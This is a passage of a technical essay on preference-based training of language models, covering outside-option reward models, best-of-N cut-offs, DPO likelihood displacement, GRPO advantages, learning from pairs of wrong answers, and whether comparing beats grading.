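If a thousand pharmacists could reject both answers, about 840 would do so with the lower pair of scores and about 90 with the higher pair, which is the lower pair with 4 added to each score. The added constant is therefore no longer arbitrary, because it changes the rejection rate.

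A score of zero means that a labeller who saw only that answer would be equally likely to accept or reject it. The threshold therefore depends on what labellers will accept, and it is only as reliable as their knowledge of the drug.

The formula also handles near-duplicates poorly, because it gives each answer its own independent noise. It gives a labeller an 88% chance of rejecting a single answer that scores −2. If she sees the same overdose in two different wordings, her chance of rejecting them all falls to 79%, and with 32 wordings it falls to 19%, although the rewordings give her no reason to find an overdose more acceptable. Rho and Lee accept that similar candidates would call for a more complex model of the noise.

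The common practice of evening out a lopsided dataset is another hazard. Suppose labellers reject both answers half of the time, and a developer discards rejected pairs until they make up only a fifth of the data. Every learned score then rises by log 4, or about 1.4, according to a correction formula in Rho and Lee. An answer that should score −1 would score 0.4 and pass. HelpSteer2-Preference went further and removed every pair that annotators had marked with "neither response is valid", which left no rejections to learn from.

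### Batches and a rising bar

Rho and Lee use these scores in a procedure that generates candidates in batches. With a budget of 32 answers, the system might first generate 16 and compare the best one's score with a threshold. If the score meets the threshold, the system sends that answer. Otherwise it generates 16 more and compares the best of all 32 with a higher threshold. If that answer also falls short, the system can decline to answer, pass the request to a person, or return the best answer anyway, though the last option would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

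The bar rises with the number of candidates to offset the extra chances of error. Let F(t) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score t or less. A single such answer scores above zero with probability 1 − F(0), while the best of N independent answers scores above t with probability 1 − F(t)^N. The rule sets these equal, so that

F(t)^N = F(0).

With the 5% error rate from earlier, F(0) is 0.95. For 32 candidates, F(t) must be 0.95^(1/32), or 0.9984, so the bar must be high enough that only 0.16% of bad answers clear it. This lowers the chance that at least one of 32 bad answers clears the bar from 81% back to 5%.

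This calculation assumes that the system checks the scores only once, after generating all the candidates. If it checks after each batch and stops once an answer passes, a bad answer is more likely to get through. The chance is 1 − 0.95^1.5, or 7.4%, with two batches of 16, and 13% with eight batches of 4. Both are still far below 81%, but a developer who wanted 5% would need a somewhat higher bar.

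A bigger weakness is how Rho and Lee identify hard prompts. For each prompt they generate 150 answers and count how many the reward model scores above zero. A prompt counts as hard if a statistical test rules out a pass rate above 5% at the 1% significance level, which requires at most one pass in 150. If all 150 answers to a prompt were bad but the reward model wrongly passed 5% of them, the prompt would typically get seven or eight passes and would not count as hard. The calibration therefore tends to leave out the prompts on which the reward model makes the most mistakes.

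It also relies on very few answers. Rho and Lee searched 500 prompts, so at most 500 answers to hard prompts could have scored above zero. About one in 32 of those, or at most 16 answers, lies above the bar for 32 candidates.

### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model whose 270 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. They trained it to write positive film reviews, then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 prompts taken from negative reviews. A separate sentiment classifier scored the positivity of each continuation from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counted as acceptable.

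The researchers simulated a labeller, so no people took part. They added random noise to the two classifier scores and to a zero that stood for rejection, then recorded whichever was highest as the labeller's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and tested it on 1,000 new prompts.

False acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though the mean classifier score of the selected answers improved. The batch procedure with the rising bar, which Rho and Lee call the alignment guardrail, cut them to 63, and the mean score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. This run used two batches of 16, with a bar of 0.60 after the first and 0.75 after the second.

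The price appears in the full counts, which Rho and Lee also publish.

| Outcome | Best-of-32, cut-off at zero | Guardrail, two batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer approved | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Bad answer approved | 210 | 63 |
| Good answer withheld | 74 | 548 |
| Bad answer withheld | 177 | 336 |

These counts add up to 2,000 in each column although there were only 1,000 test prompts, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the totals. The guardrail withheld 44% of answers, up from 13% with ordinary best-of-32, and most of those were good. It approved 66% of the good answers, down from 95%. The mean score probably includes the withheld answers, because the average of the approved ones alone would most likely have risen. If so, it is a poor measure of what users lose when the system declines to answer.

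The counts also show that the check was weak at the standard cut-off. When the highest-scoring of 32 answers was bad, the reward model approved it 54% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new method, because any stricter cut-off approves fewer bad answers and withholds more good ones. Rho and Lee did not compare the guardrail with ordinary best-of-32 at a fixed cut-off of 0.75, or with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons and given a cut-off afterwards. With the cut-off left at zero, the same batches reduced the average running time by 23% but gave 225 false acceptances, slightly more than ordinary best-of-32. The reduction in false acceptances therefore came from the higher cut-off.

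A better selection rule can reduce both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) used trivia questions to test a learned rule for choosing an answer or abstaining. Given the same candidate answers as competing rules, the learned rule answered more questions and had a lower error rate on those it answered.

The film-review task was harder than real life in one way, because the simulated labellers' noise was large compared with the scores. A labeller shown two reviews with the worst possible score would reject both only 58% of the time. The task was easier in three other ways. The noise had exactly the form that the reward model assumes. Every prompt had the same standard, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn standards that differ between prompts. Finally, tone is visible in the text of a review, whereas the safety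 of a dose depends on facts that the answer may not contain.

The rise from 104 to 210 also covers all the test prompts, because Rho and Lee did not report hard prompts separately. I think the experiment shows that false acceptances can double while average quality improves, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be for a medical chatbot.

### Larger models and human raters

A study of programming tested larger models against a more objective standard. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests. They then ran a much more thorough set to find the programs that had passed by mistake. A correct program earned one point, a faulty one that had passed lost up to eight, and giving up scored zero. When faulty programs were penalized,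 the best limit on attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the basic tests on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty.

This supports the argument about hard prompts, although the system accepted the first program that passed rather than the one with the highest of N scores. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) used a similar stopping rule with two small models and found that 25 of 69 accepted answers from the first model failed the final tests, as did 11 of 62 from the second. Among answers accepted only on a retry, 8 of 15 and 2 of 13 failed. Later acceptances were therefore less reliable for the first model but not for the second, though the samples are too small to be conclusive.

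Human experts found a clearer pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, attempt each problem up to eight times. An automatic check passed any attempt whose final answer matched the known one. Three mathematicians with PhDs then examined 300 passing answers without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken. They judged 28% of the answers flawed when the model passed within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to put down to chance. Two AI judges' ratings followed the same trend, but they flagged far fewer answers as flawed, at most 24% in the hardest group.

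Many of these flaws were bad reasoning that still reached the right answer, which would matter less to someone who only wanted the answer. The check could also compare each response with the known answer, which a system answering new questions would not have. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of flaw in answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, including answers that a reward model had picked by best-of-N. Human annotators kept finding flawed solutions as N grew. This gives no reason to think that more sampling solves the problem, though it doesn't show that the share of flawed solutions rises.

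Separate work by Iyengar supports using a stricter cut-off as the number of attempts grows. Iyengar built a planning method that chooses a cut-off from a small labelled sample, and tested it on software agents fixing real faults in code. The method chose no cut-off for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. With a single attempt, a cut-off of 0.5 lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because rejecting a correct fix left nothing else to submit. Iyengar designed the method to fix as many faults as possible and counted a bad fix as no worse than none, so a developer worried about bad fixes would want a stricter cut-off.

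The outside option has been tested on a large set of human votes, though for a different purpose. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained models on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, including votes that both answers were bad. They added an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero, which gives the same formula for rejecting both answers that Rho and Lee use. But their system predicts from the prompt alone how well each of 130 language models will answer it. Using these predictions to choose a model for each prompt scored 1,389 on the site, against 1,364 for the best single model. So human rejections can be part of a useful training signal, but this trial did not test whether answers that score above zero are acceptable.

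People's standard for an acceptable answer can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared when the same people voted over time, and it remained after controls for prompt type, so rising expectations probably explain much of it.

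In the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, the rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in about five months. Under the outside-option formula, that is equivalent to lowering every answer's score by 0.5. A reward model trained on the earlier votes would give 0.3 to an answer whose score would be −0.2 based on the later votes, and a system with its cut-off at zero would keep sending that answer.

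## What does a model learn from comparisons between bad answers?

When a developer trains a model on a comparison between bad answers, the effect reaches every later user, not only the one who was sent the preferred answer. If 300 mg and 900 mg are both overdoses, learning that 300 mg is better could steer a model away from overdoses or make the smaller overdose more common. Experiments have produced both kinds of result.

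### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model that RLHF uses and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

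r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Like any constant shared by all the answers to a prompt, the Z(x) term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for one comparison is then

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

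The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It does not depend on whether either answer is acceptable, or on the probability of any third answer. The table shows three possible results of training an invented model to prefer the 300 mg answer to the 900 mg one, with β = 1.

| | 100 mg (safe) | 300 mg (chosen) | 600 mg | 900 mg (rejected) | Chance of an overdose | Loss |
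|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Result A | 17% | 60% | 17% | 6% | 83% | 0.10 |
| Result B | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Result C | 9% | 10% | 80% | 1% | 91% | 0.10 |

Results A, B and C all have the same loss. In A, the smaller overdose becomes twice as likely. In B and C, both of the compared answers become less likely, which is good because both are dangerous, but the probability moves to the safe answer only in B.

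### When both answers lose probability

DPO pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Because a model produces every answer with the same parameters, pushing down the probability of one answer can also lower that of similar answers, including the chosen one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average.

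Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When researchers trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. According to their analysis, training moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. The subtraction removes much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining direction may favor "Yes" more than "No".

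Razin and colleagues then tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request. They labeled refusals as preferred over other answers and used a reward model to break ties. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so this was mostly a failure to learn from two good answers. But refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have less similar internal representations, so they were less likely to cause the problem. Training on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. The researchers trained small models on one narrow task, so the size of the drop is a poor guide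 to what would happen to a current chatbot.

Training can keep widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers long after the chosen one has become unlikely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a training run of 1,000 passes over 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The gap in average log-probability grew from 11.7 to 128.6, although the chosen answers' log-probability had fallen from −247 to −308.

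Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked individual answers while training Llama-3-8B to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% of the time after four.

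Part of their explanation applies to bad pairs. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty for drifting covers only the answers in the dataset. In that version, if some unseen answer earns a reward at least as high as both recorded ones, the best solution cuts each recorded answer to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. When both recorded answers are dangerous, a better unseen one nearly always exists, and the cut is desirable. But the pair does not identify which unseen answer should become more likely.

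Pipano and colleagues propose a loss that strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. With this loss, only 4.21% of the summaries whose probability had been falling continued to fall. The win rate against the original model stayed near 51% through all four passes, so the loss prevented damage but brought almost no improvement.

A more common remedy adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. This prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a similar term largely prevented chosen answers from becoming less likely. But the remedy makes sense only if the chosen answer is worth keeping. On the dosage pair, it would push the model towards result A.

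### How group-relative training makes a score relative

Developers could avoid pairs and give each answer an absolute score. However, one of the main methods for training on such scores makes them relative again. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and each receives a reward R. Training then computes an advantage for each answer,

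A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table uses the version of the standard deviation in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers.

| Rewards for four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the best | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
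| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.043 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.825 | 0.043 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.1025 | 0.0043 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Some software divides by one less than the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 in every row. Subtracting the mean removes the level of the scores, so the best of four poor answers is reinforced as strongly as the best of four good ones. Lambert writes that the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences. In the last row, a gap of 0.01 that might be noise in the reward model has the same effect as a gap of 0.1.

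Subtracting the mean is useful because it makes training less noisy. AI judges that score answers one at a time often give them nearly the same score, so some developers make the signal even more relative. In *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge sees all the candidates together and must give them different relative scores, so it would rank four answers even if they were equally hopeless. Training then subtracts the group mean from these scores.

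### Groups in which every answer fails

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero (*OR Else*, 2026). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that such a group affects training only through the penalty for drifting, even if every answer is unsafe. The same is true when the signal consists only of pairwise wins. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) drops tied answers, so a group of ties changes nothing.

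What the model learns from a set of only bad answers therefore depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the model learns nothing from four answers that all recommend an overdose. If the reward is a graded score, it learns to write the least dangerous of the four more often.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often every attempt in a group gets the same pass-or-fail reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems with four attempts at each. In one run of 800 groups, all four attempts failed in 54.75% and all four succeeded in 14.5%, so about 69% of the groups gave no signal. If every problem had been equally hard, with a success rate of 25%, the share would have been 32%.

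DAPO, a method from 2025, discards groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails and draws replacement prompts. This saves computing, but the model then learns nothing from a prompt on which it always fails. Another option is to generate more attempts per prompt, so that fewer groups are unanimous. After standard training, Nie and colleagues' model reached 81.7% accuracy with eight attempts, compared with 28.4% with four.

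Nie and colleagues also tried replacing the group mean with a fixed standard, A = 2r − 1, which always gives a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1. When all four answers in a group are wrong, training now lowers the probability of each, and they prove that the expected effect is to raise the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. With four attempts, this rule reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the standard method and 25.5% before training. With eight attempts, the difference was much smaller, at 85.8% compared with 81.7%.

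The 45-point gap probably overstates the improvement in mathematical ability. When Nie and colleagues sampled many answers to 200 of the test questions, the untrained model got 81.4% right, compared with 93.2% for one model trained with the fixed standard and 85.3% for one trained with the standard method. The advantage also did not carry over to a harder set of maths problems, where training with the fixed standard led to a score of 29.3% with eight attempts, compared with 32.3% for the standard method.

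Penalising wrong answers helps only if the model already gives right ones some probability. On most of the problems, Qwen3.5-2B almost never found the right answer, and it scored 17.4% both before and after training with the fixed standard.

When only one of eight answers is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each right answer when four are right. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calls this weight disproportionate. Lone successes come mostly from hard prompts, and Rao and colleagues found that answers that pass an automatic check are more likely to be flawed on those prompts. GRPO may therefore give the most weight to the passing answers that are most likely to be flawed.

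### Training on wrong answers only

Comparisons between bad answers can still improve a model. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used four kinds of question on which some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They removed every correct answer, had language models rank the rest, and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 4,000 of the resulting pairs.

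The rankings were poor, averaging 55.3% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. The best method reached 70.9% by keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps in GPT-4o's scores. Even so, training on pairs of wrong answers raised the share of correct answers by 4.5 percentage points on average across the methods and tasks. The best method gained 7.0 points. The table breaks that result down and adds a model that Yao and colleagues trained to prefer right answers to wrong ones.

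| Task | Correct before training | After wrong-only pairs | After right-over-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | not tested |
| Knowledge puzzles | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first two tasks, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. On the route problems, training on pairs of wrong answers worked slightly better than training on pairs that included a right one, possibly because repeatedly shortening a route leads to the shortest one, while picking a less wrong option in a multiple-choice question may not bring the model closer to the right one. The test sets had only about 40 to 60 questions each, so the one-point gains on the last two tasks could be due to chance.

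The best wrong-only model still failed on 70% of the route problems and 87% of the biographies. It had clearly improved, but few users would accept it for either task.

### Learning from weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale. They argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even if neither answer is better than what the model can already write. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They used DPO to train it to prefer answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, to answers from a smaller Qwen model, which averaged 45.8. Its average rose to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which was produced with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

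The benefit came from comparing the two answers. In an earlier experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of answers from weaker models. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

However, a weak model's answers can still be acceptable. GPT-4o gave the chosen Qwen answers an average of 3.98 out of 5, and the model that wrote them solved 78% of the school maths problems in one benchmark. Many of the pairs must have contained a good answer, so this experiment is much weaker evidence about sets of only bad answers than Yao and colleagues' is.

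Training on differences in quality also sometimes made the Tülu model worse. This happened when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. During that training, the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

They also prove a version of their claim for a simple yes-or-no classifier. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a worse teacher's, and can improve if

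(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s.

Each α measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well a model matches the truth: α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. The quantity s measures how closely the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's errors. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53% (α values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1), the student can improve as long as s is below 0.09. If the student is right 90% of the time, the limit drops to about 0.02, so the same teachers are less likely to help a better student.

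The proof has little bearing on pairs of wrong answers because it allows only two possible labels. Two wrong labels are then identical and their effects cancel, so the student learns only from pairs that contain a right label. The proof also relies on the teachers' errors being mostly unrelated to the student's, which may not hold for language models that learned from similar data.

### Learning a reward from best-of-N data

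Developers often create comparisons by generating N answers, choosing the best and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, where the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same model, the learned reward is

r(x, y) = log[P_best(y|x) / P_base(y|x)] + c(x),

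where P_base is the probability that the model writes y, and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N draws. This reward ranks answers in the correct order, but the free constant c(x) is still there.

If no single answer is very common, the formula is close to (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of the model's own answers that are no better than y. An answer's score therefore depends on its rank among the model's drafts. With N = 4, an answer better than 90% of the drafts scores 1.76 higher than the median draft, whether the drafts are all sound or all recommend an overdose.

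Raising N widens these gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few examples. But it also concentrates the comparisons on the very best answers, leaving fewer between middling ones. On a standard preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 set needed half as many generated answers. On artificial data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

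For safety, Pukdee and colleagues advise generating many mediocre answers, which are flawed but not obviously dangerous, because they widen the learned gap between harmful and acceptable answers. In their test on PKU-SafeRLHF, including more low-scoring answers improved the reward model's accuracy, and including more high-scoring ones reduced it. The test measured only whether the model ordered pairs correctly.

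### When repeated improvement reaches the threshold

Comparing bad answers can show a model how to improve without showing when its answers are good enough. Suppose the true quality of a model's typical answer is −3 and the threshold for acceptability is zero. A developer repeatedly generates new answers, compares them and trains the model on the results. If the first round raises quality by 1 and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the typical answer crosses the threshold in the fifth round. If each later round adds only 60% as much, the total gain never exceeds 2.5, and quality levels off just below −0.5.

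In both cases, every new version beats the one before it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates would show the size of each step but not whether the model had started at −3 or −2. If it had started at −2, the same steps would have taken it almost to +0.5.

Repeated comparison will therefore bring a model past the threshold only if the gains add up to more than the initial shortfall. This requires judges to keep ranking correctly as the answers improve, which may get harder. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has said that comparisons help most while outputs are poor. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which the reward favors a wrong answer. A model answers a question 32 times, and 18 of the answers agree on a wrong result while 10 are right. If the majority answer is rewarded, GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely, and repeating the process makes the right one harder to recover.

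Comparisons between bad answers can teach a model to give acceptable ones only if the quality that wins comparisons also makes an answer acceptable. A model that learns to explain overdoses more clearly could win every comparison without getting any safer. Training must also shift probability from bad answers to acceptable ones, which is more likely if the model already produces some acceptable answers or if, as with the route problems, small improvements to bad answers lead to acceptable ones.

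Even a model that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that used 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. After training, it produced 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. If the developer had wanted eight headings, the training would have overshot that number, and the developer would have had to count the headings to know when to stop.

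## Is comparing easier than grading, especially for a weaker judge?

Developers accept comparisons that set no minimum standard of quality largely because they expect judges to compare better than they grade. That expectation combines the claims that comparing takes less effort, orders answers correctly more often, and is harder to exploit. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a judge could order honest answers well and still be easy to fool.

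### Christiano's case for comparing

Paul Christiano makes the strongest case for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his blog on AI control. He imagines rating his approval of an AI system's action from 0 to 1, and finds this hard because he often lacks "an absolute sense of how good an option is in isolation". His opinion of an action depends on what else the system could have done.

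The ratings would also have to be sensitive and consistent. If a slightly better answer doesn't get a higher rating, the system isn't rewarded for the improvement. But if the pharmacist rates one answer 0.62 on Monday and sees an improved version that deserves 0.63 on Friday, a small drift in her standards could reverse their order. If she sees both answers together, she only has to notice which is better.

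Christiano writes a comparison as a function C(a, b) between −1 and 1, which is positive when answer a is better and satisfies C(a, b) = −C(b, a). If every answer has a hidden quality V, then C(a, b) can be V(a) − V(b), and the best answer is the one with the highest V. But some judges' comparisons don't fit any such V. This can happen when a judge prefers whichever answer wins on at least two of accuracy, clarity and completeness.

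| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge comparing answers in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no answer is best. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who can we trust?* that AI judges do produce such cycles. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent orderings in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for the larger Llama-3-70B.

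Christiano's solution is to treat the comparison as a zero-sum game. Two players each submit an answer, and C(a, b) is the amount the first player wins from the second. At the minimax equilibrium, each player chooses answers with probabilities that make the worst possible outcome as good as possible. In the example, that means using each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A developer can aim for this equilibrium by rewarding a model's answers according to how they fare against its other answers, though the training may not converge.

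The equilibrium guarantees only that no alternative reliably beats the answers it uses. For any alternative, there is some plausible third answer against which the equilibrium answer does at least as well as the alternative. Christiano thinks this is good enough for most of the uses he has in mind, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are acceptable. If A, B and C recommend 300, 400 and 500 mg of the painkiller, whose limit is 100 mg, the equilibrium is to recommend each overdose a third of the time. A safe answer would replace them only if the system could produce it and the judge preferred it to all three.

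The payoffs would not reveal the problem either. Because C(a, b) = −C(b, a), a model that plays against itself has an average payoff of zero, whether its answers are all safe or all overdoses.

### Ties and incomparable pairs in the 2017 experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually responded within three to five seconds. On the robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward.

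A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded a preference as a probability of 1 for the chosen clip and a tie as a probability of ½ for each. They left incomparable pairs out of the data. For a tie, the training loss is

−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P),

where P is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip. This is smallest when P is ½, which means that the two clips have equal rewards, whether both are good or both are bad. The researchers shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, since their level was arbitrary.

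"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" allowed for careless mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of a preference is then 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability plus 0.05, so it never exceeds 95%. Without this adjustment, one mistake on an obvious pair would count as strong evidence that the two clips were close in quality.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But one of their experiments suggests that comparisons can also help for a reason unrelated to the judge. They replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward, and trained the reward model on either its comparisons or the exact rewards. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, although the program made no grading errors. The researchers think this is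 because the rewards varied so much in size that their exact values were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better.

### What a comparison cancels

The statistical argument for comparing is that it removes errors common to both answers. Suppose a judge's grade is the answer's true quality q, plus her leniency b, plus an error e specific to that answer. The difference between her grades for A and B is

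(q_A + b + e_A) − (q_B + b + e_B) = (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B).

When one judge assesses both answers, her leniency affects them equally and so cancels out. For example, suppose that leniency varies between judges with a standard deviation of 2, that errors specific to each answer have a standard deviation of 1, and that answer A is truly better than answer B by 1. If different judges grade the two answers, A gets the higher grade about 62% of the time. If one judge with constant leniency assesses both, this rises to 76%.

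The subtraction does nothing about errors that favour one of the answers, such as a weakness for confident prose.

Comparisons also carry less information. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, while a score with 100 possible values could provide more than six. Since two scores can be compared to see which is higher, asking for scores might seem never to be worse.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed that this reasoning fails for people. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants gave each item a number, and others said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

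| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
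| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no known answers, so their error figures measure how often participants disagreed. Comparing was more accurate or more consistent in every task, and it was also faster. Some of the time saved may be because pairing items reduces the number of answers needed. Still, the results support the claim that comparing takes people less effort.

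The advantage in accuracy varied a lot between tasks. When people estimated distances between cities, their numbers gave the wrong order almost as often as guessing would. When they compared the distances directly, the error rate was 17%. Many people probably know which pair of cities is farther apart without having a good sense of miles. With spelling mistakes, a person has to find the errors in both paragraphs either way, and comparing still produced the wrong answer 40% of the time. Similarly, if a weak judge can't find the faults in an answer, comparing it with another answer won't give the judge the missing knowledge.

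Shah and colleagues also worked out when lower noise makes up for getting only one bit. They looked at the average squared error in the estimated quality of d items after n judgments, using the best possible method and the worst case for it. For scores with noise of standard deviation σ_c, this error is dσ_c²/n. For comparisons with noise σ_o, it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n,

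where κ is at most ¼ and gets smaller as the items' qualities spread further apart relative to the noise. Widely spread items are harder because the result of each comparison is nearly certain, so it reveals little about the size of the gap.

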